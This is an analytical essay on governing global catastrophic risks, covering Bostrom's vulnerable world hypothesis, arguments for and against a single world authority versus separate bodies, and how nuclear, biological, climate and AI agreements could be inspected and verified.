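- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis is therefore mostly about global catastrophic risk, and a mandate limited to existential risk would miss much of what worries Bostrom. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

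Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In type 1, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, will very probably use it to devastate civilisation. His model is nuclear weapons that are easy to make. A technology that does more damage per attack can be harder to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

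In type 2a, a few powerful actors have the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because its missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear alone could have started a war. Experts still disagree about how high the actual risk of nuclear war was. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war, while scholars such as Kenneth Waltz have held that the risk was always very low. Bostrom also puts a race to build superintelligent AI in this type, since the leader might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

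Type 2b covers harm from a great many actors, each with a reason to do something slightly damaging. The example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.

Type 0 is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. In 1945 their predecessors had relied on a calculation, which turned out to be correct, that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Even a perfectly coordinated world would be exposed to type 0, because by definition its leaders would have gone ahead with the technology, believing that the benefits outweighed the risk. An authority could help only by being better at spotting the danger.

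### From vulnerability to policing and governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing especially dangerous research makes sense. Changing people's motives would achieve too little. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might cut type 1 risk (mass destruction by individuals or small groups) by only 5–10%, because for some technologies one such person would be enough. The other two options are preventive policing within states and global governance.

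Type 1 risks call for policing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people today. To stop them all, states would have to watch everyone. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers intervene if something looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

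Type 2a risks need global governance because the threat comes from states, which will not police themselves. Better domestic surveillance might even make them more formidable in war. An effective world body could order states to dismantle the weapons and send inspectors to check that they have. Type 2b risks also need global governance, to make free riders do their share, but they rarely require close surveillance. Emissions, for example, build up slowly, so a state can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

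Some dangers need both surveillance within countries and a world authority that can require it. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger the rest, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom also doubts that governments would have time to act if they waited for a clear warning. Treaties can take decades and a surveillance system would take years to build, but a blog post explaining how to misuse a laboratory's results might leave only hours or days to respond.

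Bostrom calls this a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as running background checks on laboratory staff and limiting synthetic DNA to a few closely monitored suppliers.

The argument doesn't fit an all-risk authority well. One superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would meet the argument's requirements as well as an international body would, so supporters of a shared and lawful authority need a further argument for making it shared and lawful. The specimen mandate also falls short of what the hypothesis requires, because licences and trade sanctions can restrain companies and states but would not stop one person with a home laboratory.

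### Arguments from long-run trends

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball. In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) thinks that the direction of technology makes one almost inevitable. More advanced technology lets people produce larger effects at lower cost, and nearly anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this trend continues long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply. With 8 billion people, somebody will want to. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in a given year, the world could expect eight attempts a year. Huemer had known of no very strong argument against libertarianism until this one.

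Huemer looks at three responses. Restricting the most dangerous technologies has worked while there have been few of them, but nobody can foresee them all. Defences have the same problem, and usually cost more than attacks. When the Soviet Union considered a missile shield, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara replied that America would build more missiles. The third response is to monitor everyone all the time, especially officials. Huemer also lists "a better alternative" as a fourth option, but leaves it blank and asks readers to fill it in.

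The extrapolation is doubtful, because a trend towards more powerful tools doesn't show that one amateur will ever be able to kill everybody, or that no defence will arrive first. The argument also supports surveillance more than world government. To justify world government, Huemer would need Bostrom's point that a single unmonitored country could be enough for disaster.

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a 2025 working paper by Jebari and Adler published by Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, starts from political trends instead. A "world system of governance" is any set of global institutions that greatly reduces war between states, has authority that states accept as legitimate for settling disputes, and makes cooperation much easier. It could be a close union of states or a single world state. Jebari and Adler argue that it would lower extinction risk by preventing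 wars between great powers, ending the rivalry that makes them careless, and solving collective action problems. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the danger of such rivalry. It could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. A world system of governance might also help with asteroid defence. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that without institutions to build trust, a deflection system would increase the risk of extinction, because it could also be used to push an asteroid towards the Earth.

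Much of this conclusion follows from the definition, since a system defined as preventing wars will reduce the risks that come from wars. A drafter still needs to know whether a particular treaty would produce such a system. Jebari and Adler don't estimate how much the risks would fall. They do answer the philosopher David Thorstad, who had argued that a world government would have only about 20 times as much incentive to protect humanity as the US government has now. They reply that the gain comes from ending rivalry between states, whatever any one government's incentives are. I find that convincing for nuclear war but less so for a laboratory accident, which can happen without rivalry.

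Timing is a bigger problem. Jebari and Adler expect such a system within a few centuries, and the political scientist Alexander Wendt, one of the theorists they rely on, guesses it will take about 200 years. If Ord's 1 in 6 applied to each century, the chance of an existential catastrophe over those 200 years would be about 31%.

### Two replies

Maxwell Tabarrok, in a reply to Bostrom, argues that technology supplies antidotes as well as dangers. Surveillance might stop a bioterrorist, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. If every dangerous technology has an antidote that can be discovered, faster research by more people makes it likelier that the antidote arrives in time. Tabarrok also argues that a government able to solve a coordination problem may not do so. Most states subsidise fossil fuels or farming despite the harm to everyone else,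 and a world government would face the same lobbies with less oversight. It would also have reasons to keep dangerous weapons for itself and to suppress rivals, which could end in permanent tyranny.

The point about lobbies seems to me stronger than the one about antidotes, because an antidote protects nobody until factories have made it and people are using it. It also has to work everywhere, even though a dangerous technology may need to be used only once, in one place, to do its damage. Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could bring some easy gains, so the disagreement with Bostrom is mainly about universal surveillance and a state powerful enough to run it.

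Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also challenge the need for a world authority. They ask what the United States should spend on prevention if it cares only about Americans and uses the same accounting it applies to road safety. Their package of measures, which includes vaccine prototypes, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear risk reduction and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

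Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With less cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit more than 20 times the cost.

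The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, which they defend as a low bar. Nobody has measured the effect, but on their cautious figures the package would break even at about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error. In Barrett's terms, much prevention is closer to asteroid defence than it looks, because one rich country would gain from paying for it alone.

The sums also show the limits of national self-interest. If the same 0.1-point reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition could share the cost. A smaller country, with a tenth of America's population, would gain about $65 billion from the original package, so it would never fund the package alone. Domestic spending also cannot make a foreign laboratory or AI developer more careful.

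Still, the finding is a problem for supporters of a world authority. If the United States is neglecting measures that would save enough American lives to justify their cost, the lack of a world authority can't be the reason. The same governments, with the same habits, would also vote on the authority's budget.

### Twenty developers

A hypothetical example shows when one developer outside the authority matters. Suppose twenty AI developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that all twenty avoid one is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 18.2%. Now suppose an authority's rules cut each developer's chance from 1% to 0.1%. The second column of the table gives the results for independent developers, and the third assumes that all of them would fail together because of the same hidden flaw.

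| | Independent | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| Rules for all twenty | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| One developer stays outside | 2.9% | 1.0% |

When the risks are independent, rules for nineteen countries still provide about 95% of the benefit of covering all twenty, although the outsider accounts for about a third of the remaining risk. An authority could therefore start work before the last country joins, but it would have to watch for dangerous projects moving to the outsider. If the outsider's own risk rose to 10%, the total risk would be 11.7%. An outsider risk of about 17% would cancel the whole benefit of the rules.

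If all the developers share one flaw, twenty are no more dangerous than one, so the total risk starts much lower. But the developer outside the rules then cancels their whole benefit, because its system keeps the flaw that the rules remove everywhere else. This assumption moves AI from Barrett's total-effort class to the class in which the least careful actor determines the outcome.

The truth is probably between the two columns. If about half of each developer's risk came from a shared flaw, the total without rules would be about 10%, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of the risk is shared. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) notes the concern that AI agents built partly from the same components could have the same vulnerabilities. Its comparison of research on AI safety and AI ethics found only six papers that connected the two fields on the safety of many systems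 together.

A world authority could itself add to the overlap by making every developer use the same safety method. If that method had a 0.5% yearly chance of failing everywhere at once, the total risk under universal rules would rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. That increase is a small drawback here, but it would be larger if nobody had tested the method properly.

Neither column reflects how developers react to one another. Members of the agreement might abandon the rules to keep up with an outsider that was pulling ahead. If five of the nineteen members did so, the yearly chance of disaster would rise from 2.9% to 7.2%.

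## One body for all risks or a separate body for each

A careless laboratory and a careless AI developer may both need supervision by a global body, but not necessarily the same one. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) considered a smaller version of this choice, whether one institution should handle the international problems that AI raises. They compared trade, most of which comes under the World Trade Organization (WTO), with the environment, where hundreds of treaties overlap, and discussed six criteria. They chose their cases as illustrations, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

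### Lessons from trade and the environment

A single body has more political influence over states and rival organisations than separate bodies do. Environmental treaties have no central authority, and none of them has to defer to the UN Environment Programme when mandates overlap. From 1987, for example, countries replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the Montreal Protocol, although HFCs are potent greenhouse gases. The parties did not agree to phase down HFCs until the Kigali Amendment, nearly three decades later. A body responsible for both ozone depletion and climate change could have weighed the two harms much earlier.

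The WTO shows how much influence a central body can have. Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. This influence is not obviously good, since restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. Cihon and colleagues also concede that the WTO's influence may simply reflect the power of the states behind it, above all the United States. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals court stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. An authority over all existential risks would have the same weakness, and its failure could do more harm.

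Efficiency and participation also favour one body, though less clearly if it covers every risk. Separate institutions each need meetings, reports and staff, and poorer countries can't afford to attend everything. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, all rich, were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that about a hundred were party to none. Cost is only part of the reason, because several of those initiatives choose their members. A single AI body would at least hire scarce machine-learning specialists once instead of several times. A body for every risk would save on offices and travel but would still need separate virologists, weapons inspectors and climate scientists.

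Large negotiations are slow. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. Talks about new technologies are harder still if a few states hold most of the stake in them, or if companies know much more than governments. Both are true of AI, and adding nuclear weapons and emissions to the agenda would give every government more reasons to hold out.

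A central body can also be easier to capture, because lobbyists have a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. If a flagship institution fails in public, governments may lose confidence in better schemes later, whereas a group of separate bodies fails completely only if all of them fail at once. Separate bodies can still be captured, because powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to every meeting. The specimen mandate includes two of the remedies that Cihon and colleagues suggest, a 20-year expiry date and a procedure for adding activities.

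The trade-off between more members and stricter rules is a bigger obstacle for an all-risk authority than for a single-risk one. In 2015 negotiators kept most of the Paris Agreement free of legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States still left. Drafters of a treaty on one risk can write strict rules for a "critical mass", the smallest group of countries whose membership would make the treaty work. But that group differs by risk: nine states for nuclear war, the large emitters for climate change, the few countries that host frontier developers for AI, and almost every country for pandemics. An authority with a single membership list would need to admit nearly every country to make its pathogen rules work, and would then have to write nuclear and AI rules that nearly all of them could accept.

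Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution is likely to give the best result. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from the UN's trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners have done it too. After talks elsewhere stalled, they helped create a new forum that produced the Ottawa Treaty banning landmines. A single body would in principle leave no other institution to turn to, but a dissatisfied power could still create a rival.

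China is trying something similar for AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues compared fifteen AI agreements and institutions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). They found no existing multilateral body that combined the three features of China's proposal, which would admit any sovereign state, apply no test of values and put economic development first. As of June 2026 the organisation still had no settled budget or voting rules. If an all-risk authority lost a member to a rival of this kind, it would lose access to that country's laboratories and reactors as well as its AI developers. Under the current system of separate bodies, the United States could leave the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement without leaving the International Atomic Energy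 Agency.

Policy coordination could favour either design. A central body gives states one place to settle conflicts between rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate without one. Several international organisations have tried to cut emissions in their own fields at the request of the climate convention's members, and separate trade treaties merged into the WTO, though it took decades. Central coordination is attractive for AI because rules on compute or data would affect almost every use of the technology. Warheads, pathogens, power stations and AI models share no comparable input that one set of rules could cover.

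Cihon and colleagues support centralisation only when the issues form a coherent set and the institution is adaptable, with a manageable mandate. They warn that locking in a badly designed institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Even AI may not be coherent enough, because some experts regard it as a collection of unrelated technologies. The four main existential risks have little in common except their severity, so an all-risk authority starts at a disadvantage on these criteria, and its supporters need an argument that doesn't also apply to trade.

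### The case for one body

The best argument for a single body is that existential risks make one another worse. *How to save the world*, a European Leadership Network handbook by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, maps the connections. AI could teach a malicious group how to build a pathogen. Software that watches for incoming missiles could raise a false alarm, or hackers could break into it. Shortages of water and habitable land could lead to wars, while heat and flooding could damage the bases that hold nuclear weapons. A major biological attack might provoke nuclear retaliation. Some connections may reduce risk. For example, AI may also speed up vaccine development. The map has no estimates of how strong any connection is, so it can't show how much danger specialised bodies would miss.

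Agencies can handle many of these connections by sharing information, without merging. A pathogen agency can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, whether or not AI helped design the sequence. An AI agency can test whether models give dangerous help with biology. Cases where reducing one risk increases another are harder. For example, countries may build reactors to cut their emissions, and some may use the technology for secret weapons programmes. A climate agency would welcome the reactors, but a nuclear agency would worry about them. A body with authority over both risks could impose a compromise, which nobody did for HFCs until the Kigali Amendment.

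A single body would also be better able to notice dangers that fall between fields. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, asked experts which of the 302 hazards in a UN-backed catalogue could escalate into a global catastrophe. From 254 responses they drew up a list of ten, including pandemics, nuclear winter and war between states. The respondents also noted that the catalogue omitted climate change and AI, which Stauffer and colleagues consider the two processes most able to create or worsen other hazards. The list is weak evidence, since it includes harmful algal blooms and only 26 people gave a view on war. But the omissions are a good reason to have someone look across all the fields.

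Stauffer and colleagues also describe ten characteristics that the worst hazards tend to share, such as exponential growth, global reach and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. A new hazard will probably have some of them, so a single body for all risks could prepare for it without knowing what it will be. This is an advantage over single-risk bodies, which would leave unidentified hazards uncovered. Stauffer and colleagues still don't recommend a world authority, because they think no single institution has the legitimacy to act alone on a global scale.

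The remaining argument for one body is that it could move money to where it would do the most good. Separate funding left the biological weapons treaty with a tiny fraction of the staff of the chemical weapons treaty, which is hard to defend. But ranking risks is also difficult. Suppose the authority divided $1 billion among the four main risks in proportion to Ord's 2020 estimates.

| Risk | Ord's estimates | AI ten times lower, nuclear war ten times higher |
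|---|---|---|
| AI | $739 million | $184 million |
| Engineered pandemics | $246 million | $613 million |
| Nuclear war | $7 million | $184 million |
| Climate change | $7 million | $18 million |

Errors of the size Aird thought possible would move more than half of AI's money to other risks. Dividing the budget by the size of each risk would also be a mistake, because money should go where the next dollar removes the most risk, and estimates of that are even scarcer. In practice the members would bargain over the shares, and countries facing rising seas would be unlikely to vote to spend only $7 million on climate change.

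### The case for several bodies

Specialists would do most of the work under either design. A single body's governing board would have to rely on its departments to judge evidence on uranium enrichment, viral genetics, climate models and AI training, and each department would then resemble a separate agency. Separate agencies can also try different approaches. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a theoretical paper on institutions, holds that multiple centres of governance find workable rules faster and are harder to manipulate. Such experiments are useful for reporting rules or laboratory training, but less so where a single failure could leave no chance to try again.

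The larger worry is that one dispute could block everything. Suppose, for illustration, that negotiators have a 60% chance of agreeing on each of four risks and that the outcomes are independent. If they put all four into one package, they must agree on every part, and the chance of that is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Supporters of packages reply that bargaining across subjects makes agreement easier, so the last column uses a 90% chance for each part.

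| | Four separate treaties | One package | One package, with bargains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of risks covered | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Chance that AI is covered | 60% | 13% | 66% |
| Chance that no risk is covered | 3% | 87% | 34% |

Bargaining would have to raise each part's chance of success from 60% to about 88% for the package to cover as many risks, on average, as separate treaties. But this assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently, which favors separate treaties. If the same dispute between the United States and China would block all four treaties, both designs have a 60% chance of covering all four risks and a 40% chance of covering none.

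Bargains can also make a treaty easier to sign but less safe. In trade, a country that gives way on textiles can make up the loss with better terms for its farmers. A government might accept fewer warheads if the others raised the AI threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁷, but fewer warheads would not make up for a disaster caused by a model below the new threshold. Under the specimen mandate, the same members would vote on all five activities, so they would have constant opportunities for such deals. A warning sign would be a looser rule for one risk that passes on the same day as a stricter rule for another, without new evidence about either.

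### Planetary bodies with one task each

Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman propose a middle course in *Children of a Modest Star* (2024). Blake is a political scientist and Gilman a historian, both at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. They want institutions with authority above the state, each managing a single problem, such as the climate, pandemics or biodiversity, and they reject "one hegemonic world Leviathan". The proposal draws on David Mitrany, who argued in the 1940s for international organisations built around particular functions.

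Blake and Gilman's guiding principle in *Governing for the planet* is subsidiarity, which assigns each task to the smallest-scale institution that can do it effectively. A climate body would decide only how much carbon the world may emit each year. National governments would decide who bears the cost, and local ones would work out how to make the cuts. This avoids a problem with the specimen mandate's climate item, which could require each country to get the authority's permission for its emissions. A Planetary Pandemic Agency would be more intrusive, with power to monitor outbreaks and enforce preventive measures anywhere. Experts would be central to decisions in both bodies, and they would answer to new kinds of democratic public instead of to member states.

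Blake and Gilman argue against a world state mainly because of scale. Greenhouse gases mix across the whole atmosphere, but droughts and floods strike particular places, so no single level of government can manage climate change. This is a good argument for having several levels, but it doesn't show that the top level should have a separate body for each problem. Their own emphasis on how closely the Earth's systems are connected suggests otherwise. Clearing a forest, for instance, adds carbon to the air and can help diseases spread, so a climate agency and a disease agency would both want a say in it.

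Blake and Gilman describe two bodies in detail, one for the atmosphere and one for pandemics, and name AI only as a possible planetary issue. In Sluga, Dalby and colleagues' *Roundtable XXVI-24* (2025), a set of reviews of their book, the geographer Simon Dalby noted that it does not discuss national security. Blake and Gilman agreed that the subject needed more work, but added that "you cannot deter a virus". Governments can deter each other, however, and much of the danger from nuclear weapons and AI comes from rivalry between them. Blake and Gilman also leave open who would pay for the planetary bodies and what would happen if a state refused to obey. A friend of theirs kept asking, "Where are the guns?" A single-risk body would need to answer that question as much as an all-risk authority would.

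### Which functions to share

Drafters can also use subsidiarity to decide how many risks a body should cover. They would give a function to a shared body only if single-risk bodies could not do it equally well.

| Function | Gain from sharing it across risks | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Large | One shared office |
| Standards | Small, except for spotting conflicts | Separate bodies, with a shared review |
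| Inspection | Small | Separate inspectorates |
| Emergency response | Large for relief, small for containment | Shared relief, specialist containment |
| Sanctions | More pressure, but more collateral damage | Separate rulings and penalties |

Forecasting is the easiest function to share, because a forecast doesn't bind anyone and a mistaken one does limited harm. A shared office could study how AI changes biological risk, a question that an AI agency and a health agency might each leave to the other. It should publish disagreements as well as averages, because a single official number would hide important information when experts and superforecasters differ tenfold on the chance of extinction.

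Standards depend on specialist knowledge, so a shared body would add little to the drafting. It could, however, prevent a standard for one risk from worsening another, as happened with HFCs. Before an agency adopted a standard, the foresight office might have 60 days to report on its effects on other risks, and the agency would have to reply in public. Central review becomes more useful as the number of agencies grows, because four agencies form six pairs that could conflict, while ten form 45.

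Merging inspectorates would save less money than it seems. Suppose each of four cost €70 million a year, as the chemical weapons organisation did, for a total of €280 million. If a fifth of that went on administration and a merger halved administrative spending, the saving would be €28 million, or 10%. But every inspection in a country would then depend on its government's relationship with a single body. When Iran suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors in 2025, it had no reason to shut out inspectors from other bodies. A government that fell out with a combined inspectorate over nuclear sites could also bar it from laboratories and data centres.

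A single emergency plan for feeding people would work after several kinds of disaster. Stauffer and colleagues cite estimates that a nuclear winter could starve up to 5 billion people, and that a very large volcanic eruption could deprive 1–2.9 billion people of their food supply. They put the chance of an eruption of that size at 1 in 6 per century. Stopping the hazard itself, however, takes specialists, because isolating infected people and shutting down a data centre have almost nothing in common.

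Shared sanctions would put more pressure on a state, but they could leave no penalty in reserve for other violations. If a country lost all its trade with other members for breaking the emissions rules, the authority would have no trade penalty left to deter that country from hiding a pathogen programme. A better system would reserve a separate penalty for each risk. For example, each treaty might allow members to add up to 5 percentage points to their tariffs on an offender's goods. A state in breach of all four treaties could then face an extra 20 points, and could remove 5 by complying with any one of them.

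A framework convention could combine these arrangements. The main treaty would set up the foresight office and the relief fund, and a separate protocol for each risk would have its own members, inspectors, penalties and exit clause. Cihon and colleagues also favour a modular design, in which smaller groups can act on particular issues. Chesterman argues that major changes in world order follow crises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The next crisis will probably involve one risk more than the others, and a framework convention would let governments add a protocol for that risk without renegotiating the rest.

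The parties could merge more functions later if separate protocols worked badly. Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring whether institutions have conflicting rules, work together, and fill gaps without being told to. A conflict that lasted for years, like the one over HFCs, would be evidence for giving the centre power to overrule the protocols. So would a new danger that the foresight office had identified but no protocol had addressed.

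## What the body could check: inspection for nuclear, biological, climate and AI risks

The specimen mandate would let the authority license dangerous activities and fine violators, but it could enforce its rules only where it can detect violations. Its ability to do so differs widely between the four main risks. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and satellites can measure methane. But nobody can tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory by its equipment alone, and a finished AI model is easy to hide because it fits on a single disk.

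### Nuclear material and warheads

The IAEA's basic method is to check a state's records of nuclear material against what it holds. The state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has at each site and reports every transfer. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, then leave seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. If the records and the stock differ by more than measurement error can explain, the agency asks the state to explain the difference.

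The agency aims to detect a loss of nuclear material before a state could turn it into a weapon. It works with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that contains at least 20% of that isotope). IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) gives one month as the goal for detecting the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

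Iran shows how much the method depends on access. Inspectors made almost daily visits before the attacks of June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The stock should be checked within a month, but nobody has verified it since, so by November 2026 the check was about 16 months overdue. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency doesn't know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is, because Iran announced it the day before the first strikes.

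Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, which have twice followed agency findings. Whether or not that is true, a government that expects an inspection report to lead to an attack has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Governments would have the same fear about inspections of military laboratories or data centres.

Bookkeeping also covers only what a state declares. Iraq passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers, and they found a large secret enrichment programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site that the agency had visited regularly without entering the buildings where that work was done.

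The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's inspection agreement. It gives inspectors more information, short-notice access to more places and the right to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium long after a site has closed. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) refers to undeclared locations in Iran where the agency detected nuclear material. The agency found it more than a decade after much of the work there had ended, so sampling is better for working out what a secret programme did than for stopping it in progress.

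According to IAEA figures for 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive inspection agreements also had the stronger Additional Protocol in force. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states. In the others, it could conclude this at most about the material that governments had declared. The agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and public information there, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024).

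None of this would verify the specimen mandate's limit of 1,000 warheads. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on selected missiles. The visits stopped in 2020. The two countries have never let each other count the warheads in storage, so a limit on all warheads would depend on methods that governments have tried only in exercises.

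### Biological laboratories

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff, ran much of it. An anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, partly because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

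From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing American defence research and companies' trade secrets.

The argument was self-serving, but its technical half is hard to dismiss. Biology has no equivalent of the 25 kg of uranium-235, because a few drops of a culture can grow into a dangerous amount within days. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before an inspector arrives. Making a pathogen more transmissible or more lethal, the activity in the specimen mandate, is even harder to detect, because it needs only a few rooms and a few people, and much of it looks like ordinary virology.

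Chemical weapons are easier to inspect because an army needs tonnes of them, and production on that scale leaves records. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sorts chemicals by danger and inspects the plants that handle them. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) treats the OPCW as a useful precedent for AI.

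Undeclared stocks were again the weakness. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013, yet UN investigators concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017. The treaty's strongest tool is the "challenge inspection", which lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

Biological inspection has had one notable success. After 1991 Iraq denied that it had made germ weapons. UN inspectors found from import records that it had bought tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted an offensive programme in 1995. The case suggests that an authority should track purchases, including orders for synthetic DNA, rather than search for germs. But the process took four years, even in a defeated country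 that had no right to refuse inspection, whereas a state that joined the authority by choice could leave.

The first sign of a breach may therefore be an outbreak, and even then it may be hard to tell whether a breach caused it. The WHO's expert group on the origins of Covid-19 reported in 2025 that it could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared information the group had requested.

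### Greenhouse gases

Greenhouse gas emissions are fairly easy to check. Governments estimate them mainly by multiplying the fuel a country burns by the carbon in it. Every party to the Paris Agreement is supposed to report its figures every two years, and outside experts then review them. Errors can be large. In 2015, China raised its coal-use figures for some earlier years by as much as 17%. But mines, ports and tax offices keep records of fuel, so errors of that size tend to be discovered.

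Satellites can also check emissions without anyone's consent. They can detect a leak from a single gas well, and the UN Environment Programme uses their data to warn the governments and companies responsible for large methane leaks. By late 2024 it had sent about 1,200 warnings, and only about 1% had drawn a substantive response. Better instruments would not have raised the response rate, because these leaks had already been detected.

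The same kind of evidence worked under the ozone treaty, where a government had reason to act on it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical that also warms the planet, had been rising since about 2012. A later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell within a year or two. Scientists had taken more than five years to detect the increase, which is tolerable for a gas that does its damage over decades.

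The mandate's rule on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight would be easy to check for any programme large enough to change the world's temperature. The usual proposal is to spray sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere, and satellites already track such particles after volcanic eruptions. A programme that large would also need fleets of aircraft flying for years.

### AI chips that inspectors know about

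Training a frontier AI model, like enriching uranium, takes large facilities, with thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses. But the finished model, like a germ, can be copied by anyone who has it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers made their declared models as they claim, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Evidence could come from security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually turn each of these six sources into a largely independent check. For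 now, they expect that cheats could get around the technical ones, because engineers have not yet built many of them or tested them against attack. Whistleblower schemes could start soon, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

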